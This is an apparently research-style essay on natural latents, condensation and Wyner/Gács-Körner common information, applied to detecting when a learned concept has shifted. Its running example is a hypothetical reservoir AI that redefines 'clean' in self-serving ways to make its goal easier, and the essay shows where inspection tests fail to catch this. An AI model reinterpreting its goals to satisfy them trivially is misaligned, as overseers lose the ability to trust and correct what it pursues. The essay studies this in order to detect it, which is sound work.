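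The condition does not constrain how the system classifies states without an old counterpart. Suppose seawater leaks into the reservoir for the first time, and the old model gave this zero probability. The system could count seawater as clean or not, and either choice would have zero mediation error over the old panels, because the error is averaged only over events with nonzero probability in the old model. In the formalism, a scoring rule is "splintered" when it has no unique natural extension to the new model. One of the formalism's examples is happiness and human smiles no longer occurring together.

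In physics, the word "mass" is a well-known case of the same kind. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field argued in 1973 that when Newtonians used the word, it partially referred to two quantities in relativity, proper mass and relativistic mass, but didn't determinately refer to either. If Field is right, we couldn't determine which quantity a Newtonian's goal was about, even with unlimited evidence of how Newtonians used the word.

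Finding the right variable to test is also difficult in practice. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* distinguishes a system whose goals use a human concept from one that merely tracks the concept in quotation marks. The reservoir system might have a perfect latent for what the operators call "clean", use it to predict their complaints, and still pursue $R$, in which case an inspector who tested that latent would find nothing wrong.

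### Honest corrections

The reservoir system can also have good reasons to move the boundary of "clean". Suppose the new panels reveal that half of the water the old panels called clean contains lead. An honest system would stop calling that water clean, and "clean" would then apply a quarter of the time. When the corrected label is "not clean", the old panels would show clean a third of the time and contaminated two-thirds of the time. That split again has an entropy of 0.92 bits and occurs three-quarters of the time, so the corrected concept has a mediation error of 0.69 bits over the old panels, the same as the self-serving reading.

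The honest reclassification of harmless algae is even harder to tell apart from $R$. If algae replaced chemicals in a quarter of the water, every probability in the example would be the same as for $R$. The two cases differ only in what the substance does to people who drink it, so no calculation from the panels' reports could distinguish them. The test can therefore detect that a concept has changed, but not the motive for changing it.

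Allowing small errors doesn't help distinguish an honest correction from a redefinition. If 1% of the water once called clean turns out to contain lead, the correction has an error of about 0.04 bits. But a system that counts 1% of the contaminated water as clean has the same error, so any tolerance that allows the correction also allows the redefinition.

Regulators move the boundary of safe water too, and people disagree about their motives. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits for several PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals. EWG's *Trump EPA guts landmark PFAS tap water protections* (2026), a page from an environmental campaign group, lists limits of 4 parts per trillion for PFOA and PFOS, and 10 for three others, including GenX. A water supply with 12 parts per trillion of GenX was now over the limit, though the water had not changed.

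The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's PFAS Drinking Water Regulation* explains that in May 2026 EPA proposed to rescind parts of the rule, including the GenX limit, on procedural grounds. That would put the same supply back within the rules. EPA kept the limits for PFOA and PFOS and presented the changes as making the standard workable, not weaker. EWG quotes the actor and activist Mark Ruffalo, who accuses the administration of "putting the polluters first". A chemist could measure exactly which supplies the change would affect without learning why EPA proposed it. The same difficulty arises with a learner's refined concept, although a legal limit isn't a latent in a model.

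The size of a change also doesn't show whether a concept is still about the same thing. P. F. Strawson objected to Rudolf Carnap's project of replacing philosophical concepts with more precise ones on the grounds that revising a concept changes the topic (discussed in McPherson and Plunkett 2024). Moving algae to "clean" and moving chemicals to "clean" are both changes of 0.69 bits, but only the first seems to stay on the topic of whether water is fit to drink.

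### A rule that only allows goals to get harder

One response is to look at the direction of a change. The Axionic project, which also produced the cancer example, looks for structural constraints that any coherent agent must satisfy, and it has proposed rules against convenient reinterpretation. The project's standing is modest. Its papers list David McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2 as authors, and this report relies on summaries from the website of Morningstar, a self-described AI agent. The rules rest on definitions and thought experiments, so they are best treated as suggestions to be judged on their merits.

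McFadzean (2025), in *Ontological Refinement and Semantic Transport*, lists conditions for an acceptable refinement. The new model must be able to express every distinction the old one could, and to explain why the agent drew any conclusions it now rejects. Another condition, "No Shortcut Semantics", forbids an agent to redefine meanings so that its constraints hold vacuously. This would exclude a system that called all water clean, but it less clearly excludes $R$, which still counts bacterial water as a failure.

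The stricter version is in McFadzean (2025), in *Anti-Trivialization Invariant (ATI)*. Let $S_{\text{old}}$ be the set of situations that satisfied the goal before the change and $S_{\text{new}}$ the set that satisfies it afterwards, and let $r$ map old situations to their refined versions. The rule is

$$S_{\text{new}}\subseteq r(S_{\text{old}}).$$

The agent can make a situation stop satisfying the goal by reinterpreting it, but can't make one start satisfying the goal that way. By default, situations with no old counterpart, such as the seawater, count as not satisfying the goal.

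| Change to "clean" | Mediation error over the old panels (bits) | One-way rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination splits into two kinds | 0 | allowed |
| Chemicals now count as clean | 0.69 | forbidden |
| Harmless algae now count as clean | 0.69 | forbidden |
| Water with lead no longer counts as clean | 0.69 | allowed |

The rule improves on the mediation test by allowing the correction for lead, but it still forbids the correction for algae. In McFadzean's summary, learning shouldn't make a goal easier unless the agent has discovered something predictively useful. The formal rule has no such exception, and adding one would be a mistake, because $R$ exploits the difference between bacteria and chemicals. That difference is predictively useful, since it adds half a bit to what each panel reveals about the other.

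A bigger weakness is that $r$ is the agent's own map. The agent could claim that chemical water had always been a kind of clean water, and $R$ would then satisfy the rule. The old panels help because they showed chemical water as contaminated, which fixes the old state it corresponds to. The two ideas therefore work better together, with the old observables fixing the map and the rule checking the direction of the change.

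To distinguish algae from chemicals, the inspector needs observables that reflect what people care about. Suppose the two observables are one new panel and a clinic's report of whether the water is making people ill. If the substance is algae, only bacterial water causes illness. The panel and the report each determine whether the water is bacterial, and nothing else connects them, so the reading that counts algae as clean is now the natural latent. If the substance is a dangerous chemical, the natural latent is the old concept $C$. The self-serving reading then fails mediation by 0.69 bits and can't be recovered from the clinic's report, which doesn't distinguish between causes of illness. The correction for lead also passes.

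This works only if the clinic's reports are accurate and the system can't influence them. A chemical that took decades to cause harm would look the same as algae in those reports. Somebody also has to decide in advance that "clean" is about illness.

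## Proofs for overlapping concepts: condensation

Learning more about something often splits a concept into parts, and different observations bear on different parts. Suppose the reservoir has three panels. All three show the level of the river that feeds the reservoir, $F$ (high or low), but only panels 1 and 2 show whether the water contains lead, $L$. As before, each panel adds a random digit of its own. No natural latent covers all three panels. Such a latent would have to include $L$ to explain why panels 1 and 2 give the same lead reading, but $L$ can't be determined from panel 3.

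Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with such cases. A model can have a separate latent for each set of observables, and Eisenstat proved a uniqueness theorem for the whole collection of latents. Here $F$ would belong to all three panels, and $L$ to panels 1 and 2.

### One latent for each set of observables

Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to keep the pile small. Material on differential equations should go in its own notebook, tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If it were copied into the notebooks on both subjects, the clerk would carry it twice for a visitor who asked about both.

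In the mathematical version, the questions are the observables $X_1,\dots,X_n$ and the notebooks are latents. Each non-empty set $A$ of observables has a latent $Y_A$, whose scope is $A$. Many of these latents can be constants. The latents whose scopes include $X_i$ must together determine $X_i$, so that the model loses no information. Eisenstat calls the observables "given variables" because they can be any quantities we want to ask about, including ones nobody observes directly.

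The conditioned score is the cost of a question about a set $S$ of observables:

$$\chi(S)=\sum_{A\cap S\neq\emptyset}H\big(Y_A\mid Y_{\supsetneq A}\big).$$

Here $Y_{\supsetneq A}$ means all the latents whose scopes strictly contain $A$. The score conditions on them because the clerk always fetches the broader notebooks along with a narrower one, so the narrower one can build on them. A "simple score" adds up the entropies $H(Y_A)$ without conditioning, and is never lower than the conditioned score.

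The score can't be less than $H(X_S)$, the joint entropy of the observables in question. The latents in the sum determine $X_S$, so their joint entropy is at least $H(X_S)$. That joint entropy is the sum of each latent's entropy conditioned on all the earlier ones, taking the broadest latents first. The score conditions each latent on only some of the earlier ones, so it is at least as large as the joint entropy.

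Kirchner (2026) works through a small example in *Elementary Condensation*. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two in that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". This gives 4 bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. Kirchner compares three models. The first stores each word separately, the second gives the topic a scope of all three words, and the third gives it a scope of only words 2 and 3, so word 1 must be stored in full.

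| Question | Lower bound (bits) | Words stored separately | Topic shared by all three | Topic shared by words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the model that shares the topic among all three words reaches the lower bound on every question. Eisenstat calls such a model a perfect condensation.

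### Four clusters in two groups

A larger example has 36 points on a plane, in four clusters. The clusters form two groups, and those in the same group have centres fairly close together. All four clusters have roughly the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals.

One way to model this is to generate the points in sequence, with each point depending on all the earlier ones. The model can predict the data perfectly and still score badly. The score for a question about all 36 points is exactly the lower bound, but the score for a question about the last point alone is just as high, because that point depends on every earlier variable. Many neural networks that generate data have a similar problem. They turn one long vector of random numbers into all 36 points at once, so any question requires the whole vector.

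A better model has a latent for the clusters' shape, one for each group's centre and one for each cluster's centre, plus separate noise for each point. A question about one point then requires the shape, one group centre, one cluster centre and that point's noise. The score is much closer to the lower bound for most questions, though it isn't perfect. It exceeds the bound by the uncertainty about the latents that remains after seeing the points in the question. One point gives a fair estimate of its cluster's centre but little information about the shape, so the three-way choice of shape adds up to 1.6 bits of excess to the score for a question about one point.

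### Agreement between perfect condensations

A condensation is perfect exactly when two conditions hold. First, any single observable in a latent's scope must determine that latent, which is redundancy applied to each scope separately. Second, the latents must depend on one another only through latents with broader scopes. More precisely, if two collections of latents each include everything above their members, they must be independent given the latents they share.

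The agreement theorem compares two perfect condensations $Y$ and $Z$ of the same observables. Let $Y_{\supseteq A}$ be the latent with scope $A$ together with all the latents above it, and define $Z_{\supseteq A}$ in the same way. For every $A$, each of these bundles is a function of the other:

$$H(Y_{\supseteq A}\mid Z_{\supseteq A})=H(Z_{\supseteq A}\mid Y_{\supseteq A})=0.$$

We can prove this by repeating the argument that a mediator determines anything redundant. For $A=\{1,2\}$, both $X_1$ and $X_2$ determine $Y_{\supseteq A}$, and the latents in $Z$ that they share, $Z_{\supseteq A}$, mediate between them, so $Z_{\supseteq A}$ determines $Y_{\supseteq A}$. To add $X_3$ to the scope, we apply the argument to $Z_{\supseteq\{1,2\}}$ and $X_3$. Each determines $Y_{\supseteq\{1,2,3\}}$, and $Z_{\supseteq\{1,2,3\}}$ mediates between them, so $Z_{\supseteq\{1,2,3\}}$ determines $Y_{\supseteq\{1,2,3\}}$.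 The same step works for each further observable, and swapping $Y$ and $Z$ gives the other direction.

Some data have no perfect or even approximate condensation. Demski attributes this to negative interaction information, which arises when variables are informative in combination but not in pairs. One example is two fair coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three variables are independent, so no latent except a constant could be determined by each of them alone. Storing the three separately takes 3 bits, although their joint entropy is only 2 bits because any two determine the third.

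### Converting to natural latents and back

Uniqueness for a single natural latent is a special case of the agreement theorem. A natural latent $\Lambda$ gives a perfect condensation if $\Lambda$ is the latent whose scope is all the observables, each observable $X_i$ has its own latent equal to $X_i$, and the other scopes are empty. No scope is larger than that of $\Lambda$, so the bundle at the top is just $\Lambda$. If two learners both construct condensations this way, the theorem implies that their natural latents are functions of each other.

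With approximation errors of at most $\epsilon$ in mediation and redundancy, the score is at most $2\epsilon$ above the lower bound:

$$\chi(S)=H(\Lambda)+\sum_{i\in S}H(X_i\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;H(\Lambda)+H(X_S\mid\Lambda)+\epsilon\;\le\;H(X_S)+2\epsilon.$$

The first inequality uses mediation and the second uses redundancy.

In the other direction, a condensation usually gives only a weak natural latent, which is a mediator that one can recover without any one of the observables. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* notes that earlier work on natural latents used a condition of this kind. Bundling together every latent whose scope includes at least two observables from a given set produces a weak natural latent over that set. If the condensation's score is never more than $\epsilon$ above the lower bound, the bundle's mediation error is at most $\epsilon$, and dropping any one observable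 leaves at most $\epsilon$ bits of the bundle unknown.

For the three panels, the bundle is $F$ and $L$ together. Panels 1 and 2 each report both, so we can still recover the bundle if any one panel fails. Exact weak natural latents are also unique. Once we know the value of any mediator, the observables are independent, so a quantity that we can work out whichever one of them is missing can't depend on any of them.

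An ordinary natural latent requires a further condition. If we keep a latent only if its scope covers all $n$ observables, and the rest of the bundle would add at most $\delta$ bits, then the latents we keep have a redundancy error of at most $\epsilon$ and a mediation error of at most $\epsilon+n\delta$. Panels 1 and 2 meet this condition with $\delta=0$, because both $F$ and $L$ cover them. With panel 3 included, only $F$ covers all three panels, and $\delta$ is the uncertainty about lead that remains once the river level is known.

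### Information that leaks into neighbouring concepts

Real models won't be perfect condensations, and two good models may store the same information in slightly different places. Eisenstat's approximate theorem allows for this by comparing a bundle in one model with a somewhat larger collection of latents in the other.

The simplest version uses two groups of observables, $S$ and $T$. Let $Z_S$ be all the latents in $Z$ whose scopes overlap $S$, define $Z_T$ similarly, and let $Z_{S,T}$ be those whose scopes overlap both. The argument for mediators then gives

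$$H(Y_{\supseteq A}\mid Z_{S,T})\le I(Z_S;Z_T\mid Z_{S,T})+H(Y_{\supseteq A}\mid X_S)+H(Y_{\supseteq A}\mid X_T).$$

The first term on the right measures how much $S$ and $T$ are linked in ways that their common latents don't explain. The other two measure how far each group of observables falls short of determining the concept. Larger groups make those two terms smaller, since five points locate a cluster's centre better than one. But larger groups also overlap more scopes, so the match may involve more of the neighbouring concepts.

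Kirchner's third model shows how information can leak between scopes. It places the topic at the scope of words 2 and 3, whereas a perfect condensation places it at the scope of all three words. The third model has nothing at that wider scope, so comparing the two models there suggests that 1 bit is missing. That bit is in the third model's latent for words 2 and 3, and a comparison that includes this latent accounts for it.

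An inspector using a reasonable method could make this mistake. Kirchner trained a small language model on the three-word data and could read the topic from its internal activity with perfect accuracy. But reading a variable out of a network doesn't reveal its scope. Checking which words the variable is correlated with gives all three, while deleting it and checking which predictions get worse gives only words 2 and 3, because the network can't know the topic until it has read word 1. Kirchner also calculated scores for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, but didn't test whether two models with good scores agree on their concepts, so the scores are not yet evidence for the agreement theorem in real networks.

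Sometimes the boundaries can be drawn in several equally good places. A random walk, for example, moves one step up or down at each moment. A modeller could record its position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Given the position at any moment, the path before it is independent of the path after it, so other choices of moments work equally well. If two modellers choose different moments, their variables won't match exactly, but a few of one modeller's variables will nearly determine each of the other's.

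Eisenstat has described conditions under which individual latents, not just overlapping groups of them, should correspond one to one. The main condition is that their scopes differ enough. This correspondence would limit leakage, but even perfect condensations leave another kind of freedom.

### The boundary inside a bundle

Suppose the river is high half the time, and floods wash lead out of old mines. The water contains lead three-quarters of the time when the river is high and one-quarter of the time when it is low, so it is free of lead half the time overall. The system's goal is for the water to be "clean", meaning free of lead.

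Suppose the system now redefines "clean" to mean free of lead when the river is low and containing lead when it is high. Call this variable $G$. Under $G$, the water counts as clean three-quarters of the time before the system does anything.

| Measure | Lead, $L$ | Redefined concept, $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| How often the water counts as clean | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Excess over the lower bound (conditioned score) | 0 | 0 |
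| Entropy given the river level (bits) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Entropy on its own (bits) | 1 | 0.81 |
| Information about lead (bits) | 1 | 0 |

Both versions give a perfect condensation. $G$ alone contains no information about lead, but anyone who knows the river level can work out $L$ from $G$ and $G$ from $L$, so the bundle of river level and lead is the same as the bundle of river level and $G$. The agreement theorem fixes this bundle, but it doesn't determine which variable inside it "clean" refers to.

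This result is mixed for the proposed test. Over panels 1 and 2, the single-latent test would flag even the honest concept $L$, which has a mediation error of 0.81 bits because it doesn't explain the panels' agreement about the river. Condensation removes this false alarm by using a separate latent to account for the river, but it also accepts $G$. An inspector who still has the old concept can catch the change by comparing $L$ and $G$ directly, since knowing $G$ leaves the whole bit of $L$ unknown.

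A preference for simpler models doesn't help here. The simple score is 2 bits for the pair $F$ and $L$ and 1.81 for $F$ and $G$, because lead is correlated with the river level and $G$ is not. Hu (2025) has a similar preference in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, a theory of concepts whose boundaries move, as when astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet. The theory requires the parts of a learner's experience to be recoverable from one another, and favours divisions that add few bits when one describes the parts separately. Over a long record of independent days, describing the river and the lead separately would take about 0.19 bits a day more than describing the river and $G$ separately, so this criterion would also favour the self-serving concept.

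Another observable can separate the two. Suppose the operators add a fourth panel that detects lead but not the river level. It determines $L$ but gives no information about $G$. A model that kept $G$ would have to store the fourth panel's lead reading separately, and a question about panels 1 and 4 would then take 1 bit more than the lower bound. If panels 1, 2 and 4 share $L$, the excess is only 0.19 bits. This excess remains because lead and the river level are correlated, and no latent that panels 3 and 4 both determine can account for that correlation.

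## Concepts for which no natural latent exists

The uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell point out that some distributions have none, even if we allow a given amount of error. The reservoir had one because its panels always agreed about the water. Real sensors sometimes disagree, and then an inspector won't find the unique variable. How well the test still works depends on how close a concept can come to meeting both conditions. Information theorists worked out much of the answer while trying to measure what two variables have in common, long before anyone defined natural latents.

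### What two observers have in common

Suppose Alice sees only $X_1$, Bob sees only $X_2$, and they can't communicate. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much information both could compute while being certain to get the same answer. Their measure, Gács-Körner common information, is

$$C_{GK}=\max_{f,g}\,H(f(X_1))\quad\text{such that } f(X_1)=g(X_2)\text{ with probability 1.}$$

This is the entropy of the largest redundant latent.

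Aaron Wyner proposed a different measure in 1975. Wyner common information is the least information that a variable $M$ can contain about the observables if it explains all of the dependence between them:

$$C_W=\min_M\, I(M;X_1,X_2)\quad\text{such that } X_1\text{ and }X_2\text{ are independent given }M.$$

$C_W$ is the size of the smallest mediator in bits. Wyner showed that it is also the number of random bits per pair that two machines must share to imitate $X_1$ and $X_2$ without communicating, if each has its own supply of random numbers and they have to get the dependence right over a long run.

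*Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation* (Tan, 2021) reproduces the opening page of Wyner's paper, which starts with pairs that consist of a common part and two independent private parts. The old reservoir panels are such a pair, with the verdict as the common part and the digits as the private parts. Both measures then equal the entropy of the common part, which is 1 bit. Wyner asked how far one could describe an arbitrary pair in this way.

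Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, prove that mutual information always lies between the two measures:

$$C_{GK}\le I(X_1;X_2)\le C_W.$$

An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. To see why, suppose $N$ is a natural latent. It is redundant, so its entropy is at most $C_{GK}$, and it mediates, so its entropy is at least $C_W$. This is only possible if $C_{GK}$ and $C_W$ are the same. Conversely, let $U$ be the largest redundant latent. Because each observable determines $U$, the mutual information splits into two parts:

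$$I(X_1;X_2)=H(U)+I(X_1;X_2\mid U).$$

If the mutual information equals $C_{GK}$, which is $H(U)$, then nothing is left for the last term. So $U$ mediates, and is therefore natural.

### A panel that is wrong 1% of the time

Leaving aside the random digits, suppose the first panel's verdict is a fair bit and the second panel's verdict differs from it 1% of the time. Alice sees the first verdict, Bob sees the second, and they want to compute answers that are certain to match. Both panels can show "clean", so Alice's answer for "clean" must equal Bob's answer for "clean". The first panel can also show "clean" while the second shows "contaminated", so Alice's answer for "clean" must also equal Bob's answer for "contaminated". Bob must therefore give the same answer whatever he sees, and so must Alice, which means the Gács-Körner common information is zero.

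Yu and Tan describe the general rule with a graph that has a dot for every value of each observable and a line between any two values that can occur together. Any redundant latent must have the same value throughout a connected piece of the graph, so the largest redundant latent is a label for which piece the values belong to. Panels that always match produce two pieces, one for clean and one for contaminated, but if the panels can ever disagree, however rarely, the two pieces become one.

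The other two measures barely change. The mutual information is 1 bit minus the entropy of a 1% event, or 0.92 bits. The Wyner common information is 0.99 bits by Yu and Tan's formula, and its best mediator is a hidden fair bit that each panel independently misreports about 0.5% of the time.

| Pair of observables | Gács-Körner (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that always match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
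| Second verdict blank 1% of the time | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Second verdict wrong 1% of the time | 0 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian readings with correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.58 |

The second row shows that missing data is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. A panel that is never wrong but sometimes blank still connects the graph, because a blank can occur with either verdict.

A comment on *natural latents the math* describes probabilities of zero as "extremely load-bearing" for exact natural latents, and the graph shows why. In a generic distribution, one without special coincidences, every combination of values has some chance of occurring, so the graph is connected and only a constant is redundant. A constant mediates only if the observables were already independent, in which case there was nothing to explain. A learned model rarely assigns anything a probability of zero, and even a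 one-in-a-billion chance of disagreement would leave the reservoir system without an exact natural latent.

Gaussian variables, which follow the bell curve, have the same problem. Yu and Tan show that the Gács-Körner common information is positive only if some non-constant function of $X_1$ is perfectly correlated with some function of $X_2$. No functions of two Gaussian variables can be more strongly correlated than the variables themselves. So Alice and Bob can't be certain of agreeing on anything unless the variables are perfectly correlated.

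Collecting more pairs doesn't help either. In "Common information is far less than mutual information", Gács and Körner let Alice and Bob see long sequences of readings and allow a small chance that the two answers differ. As that chance shrinks to zero, the amount Alice and Bob can extract per reading still falls to $C_{GK}$, which is zero for the noisy panels.

### The trade-off between the two errors

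A concept can still be approximately natural, and the gaps between the three measures determine how good the approximation can be. For a latent $N$, the mediation error is $I(X_1;X_2\mid N)$, as before. For redundancy, we can use a looser error, $I(N;X_2\mid X_1)$, which is the number of bits $X_2$ adds about $N$ once $X_1$ is known. We also use the same error with $X_1$ and $X_2$ swapped. The looser error is never larger than the strict error $H(N\mid X_1)$, so any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the strict error. It also stays finite for continuous latents, whose strict error is infinite.

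For every latent and every distribution, the errors obey

$$I(N;X_2\mid X_1)+I(N;X_1\mid X_2)=I(N;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1;X_2\mid N).$$

To derive this, we calculate how much information $N$ and $X_1$ together give about $X_2$ in two orders. Starting with $X_1$ gives $I(X_1;X_2)+I(N;X_2\mid X_1)$, and starting with $N$ gives $I(N;X_2)+I(X_1;X_2\mid N)$, so the two sums are equal. Adding $I(N;X_1\mid X_2)$, which equals $I(N;X_1,X_2)-I(N;X_2)$, to both sides gives the rule.

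If $N$ mediates exactly, it contains at least $C_W$ bits about the observables, so its two redundancy errors add up to at least $C_W-I(X_1;X_2)$. If $N$ has no redundancy error, it contains at most $C_{GK}$ bits about them, so its mediation error is at least $I(X_1;X_2)-C_{GK}$. For the panel that is wrong 1% of the time, these lower bounds are 0.07 and 0.92 bits respectively. Requiring exact redundancy therefore rules out every useful concept, while requiring exact mediation still allows one with small redundancy errors. The hidden bit explains all of the agreement, and each panel determines it to within 0.046 bits even by the strict measure. It is therefore a good approximate natural latent, although the noise rules out an exact one.

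A concept can also have a little of both errors. By the rule above, we can find the smallest redundancy error for a given mediation error by minimising $I(N;X_1,X_2)$ while keeping $I(X_1;X_2\mid N)$ at or below that mediation error. Wyner had already proposed this version of the problem, but it is hard because a mixture of two acceptable latents may not be acceptable, so the usual optimisation methods fail. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, solved it for Gaussian observables by proving that no latent does better than a Gaussian one.

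Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the observables, which we can take to be positive, and $\alpha$ the correlation that remains once one knows the latent. The mediation error is then $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha^2}$, and Sula and Gastpar's minimum is

$$I(N;X_1,X_2)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{(1+\rho)(1-\alpha)}{(1-\rho)(1+\alpha)}.$$

If we put this into the rule for the errors, most of the factors cancel. With the remaining error shared equally between the observables, each has a redundancy error of

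$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+\alpha}.$$

No latent with the same mediation error can have a smaller redundancy error from both observables. For a correlation of 0.8, the best combinations of the two errors include the following.

| Remaining correlation | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error per observable (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
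| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0 |

The redundancy error falls fastest when the first small part of the dependence is left unexplained. Leaving 0.05 bits unexplained, about 7% of the dependence, reduces the error by almost 40%. But an inspector who set a tolerance below 0.16 bits for both errors would reject every possible concept over these observables, including any proposed honestly.

Oddly, the errors grow as the observables become more alike. As the correlation approaches 1, the best balanced error rises from 0.16 to 0.21 bits, and the redundancy error of an exact mediator rises from 0.42 to 0.5 bits. But if the observables are identical, both errors are zero, because either observable is then a natural latent.

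The half bit comes from the second measurement. If two observables measure the same quantity equally well, adding the second roughly halves the variance of the estimate, which provides about half a bit of information however small the variance already was. For Carol's coin, a second batch of 1,000 flips adds about half a bit to what the first batch reveals about the exact bias, and so would a second batch of a million after a first batch of a million.

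This error is often harmless. If the correlation is 0.9999, the best mediator can be estimated to within about 0.01 standard deviations from one observable, and to within about 0.007 from both. Few goals depend on differences this small. An inspector can avoid most of the problem by rounding the concept, as with the coin, though it is harder to say how much is lost by replacing a noisy latent with a strict one.

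Noise matters more when a concept has many separate parts. Sula and Gastpar prove that for independent pairs of observables, the sizes of the smallest mediators add up. Suppose a concept covers 1,000 independent facts, and the two observables differ on each fact 1% of the time. If the concept explains all the dependence between the observables, its redundancy errors must therefore total at least 70 bits. Repeated measurements of a single fact instead reduce the effect of noise. If each observable combines nine independent sensors, and each sensor is wrong about the water 10% of the time, a majority vote of the nine is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Either observable then determines the water's condition to within about 0.01 bits, compared with 0.47 bits if each had only one sensor.

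Sula and Gastpar also consider concepts with several independent features, such as the temperature and cloudiness of the water, each with its own correlation between the two observables. For a given mediation error, the smallest latent reduces the stronger correlations to a common level and contains nothing about features whose correlation was already below that level. So a learner that kept its concepts as small as possible might drop a feature entirely because a sensor had become noisier, without any change in its goal.

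### Factor scores that fit equally well

Psychologists have argued for about a century about a closely related problem in factor analysis, a method that explains the correlations between test scores by a few hidden factors. Each score is a weighted sum of the factors plus its own noise. Charles Spearman used this method to argue that a general intelligence factor, $g$, lies behind people's scores on different tests. In the simplest version of the model, the factors mediate exactly, because the scores are independent given the factors. But a handful of scores doesn't determine anyone's $g$.

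Reviewing Spearman's 1927 book, Wilson pointed out that more than one variable could serve as $g$. To construct two, let $\hat F$ be the best estimate of the factor from the scores, and let $\tau$ be random noise that is independent of the scores and has just enough variance to make up what the estimate lacks. Then define

$$F'=\hat F+\tau,\qquad F''=\hat F-\tau.$$

$F'$ and $F''$ have the same relationship with every test score. They therefore fit the data equally well and have the same mediation and redundancy errors, but they can give the same person very different values. If the estimate has a correlation of $r$ with the factor, the correlation between $F'$ and $F''$ is $2r^2-1$. Louis Guttman showed that this is the lowest correlation any two such factors can have. For $r=0.707$, which most researchers would consider fairly strong, the bound is zero, so two factors that fit the data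 perfectly can be uncorrelated.

*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, June 2026) describes eight forms of indeterminacy and shows how they are related. One conclusion is that a factor model's parameters, which researchers normally inspect to decide what a factor means, don't determine its meaning. Testing more people doesn't help, because the indeterminacy remains even if one knows the probabilities exactly.

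Peeters proves that the indeterminacy disappears as the number of observed features grows without limit, provided that every factor affects a fixed share of them and its effects don't shrink towards zero. If a single factor accounts for half the variance of each of three tests, two factors that fit the data equally well could have a correlation of only 0.5. With ten tests the minimum is 0.82, and with 100 it is 0.98. Peeters therefore suggests that factor analysis may not suit traditional behavioural surveys, which have few questions, but works well for data with thousands of features. The argument also applies to models with several layers of hidden variables. If each layer has fewer variables than the one below, the most abstract factors are inferred from the fewest variables.

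Some statisticians think this is less of a puzzle than it looks. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that the factor is just an uncertain quantity, and that researchers should report a range of likely values instead of treating it as a number to recover. Peeters agrees that they should report the uncertainty, but denies that this resolves the problem, since the range still contains many incompatible ways to score people. I think Peeters's point is more relevant to a goal pointer, because a system that acts on its goal has to decide what counts as success, and a correct account of its uncertainty doesn't settle that.

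### Several readings and no privileged one

If a concept isn't natural, the test may return several competing interpretations. Suppose the reservoir's panels are poor and disagree 20% of the time, with both kinds of disagreement equally likely. "Clean" could then mean any of the following.

| Water counts as clean if | How often | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error, panel 1 (bits) | Redundancy error, panel 2 (bits) |
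|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 shows clean | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Panel 2 shows clean | 50% | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Both panels show clean | 40% | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| At least one panel shows clean | 60% | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

All four fail the test, and a cleverer definition would fail too. The panels share 0.28 bits and the smallest exact mediator has 0.71 bits, so the redundancy errors of any exact mediator total at least 0.43 bits.

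The errors don't determine whether to require both panels (the cautious rule) or accept either (the lenient rule). Swapping the words "clean" and "contaminated" turns one rule into the other, and neither condition depends on labels, so the two rules must have identical errors. But the lenient rule counts the water as clean 50% more often. A learner with a reason to prefer the lenient rule could adopt it without increasing any error.

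Comparing the new concept with the old one doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the system used to rely on panel 1 and discovers that panel 1 makes mistakes. Taking panel 2 into account is a sensible refinement, but both the cautious and the lenient rule leave 0.39 bits of the old concept unknown. The theorem gives no reason to expect a smaller loss, because panel 2 never determined the old concept.

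The amount of freedom depends on the noise. If the panels disagree only 1% of the time, the same four rules have redundancy errors of 0.08 bits or less, and the cautious rule counts the water as clean 49.5% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the lenient rule. The approximate version of the uniqueness theorem then implies that the readings are close together. So an inspector should first estimate the smallest errors that any latent could have over the chosen observables. If these are small, a large error is evidence that the concept has changed, but if they are large, a large error reveals little because even an unchanged concept would have one.

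### Whether useful concepts are natural

Wentworth and Lorell are optimistic that different minds converge on the same concepts. They note that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies narrow down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Researchers have also found apparent human concepts inside neural networks, and can combine parts of separately trained networks into one that works. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* cites similar evidence that networks' concepts are not totally alien. People also tend to have many sources of evidence about the things they name. For example, they can recognise a tree from its leaves, bark or outline, and this repetition makes the errors small. If ordinary words mostly refer to approximate natural latents, goals stated in those words will often refer to them too.

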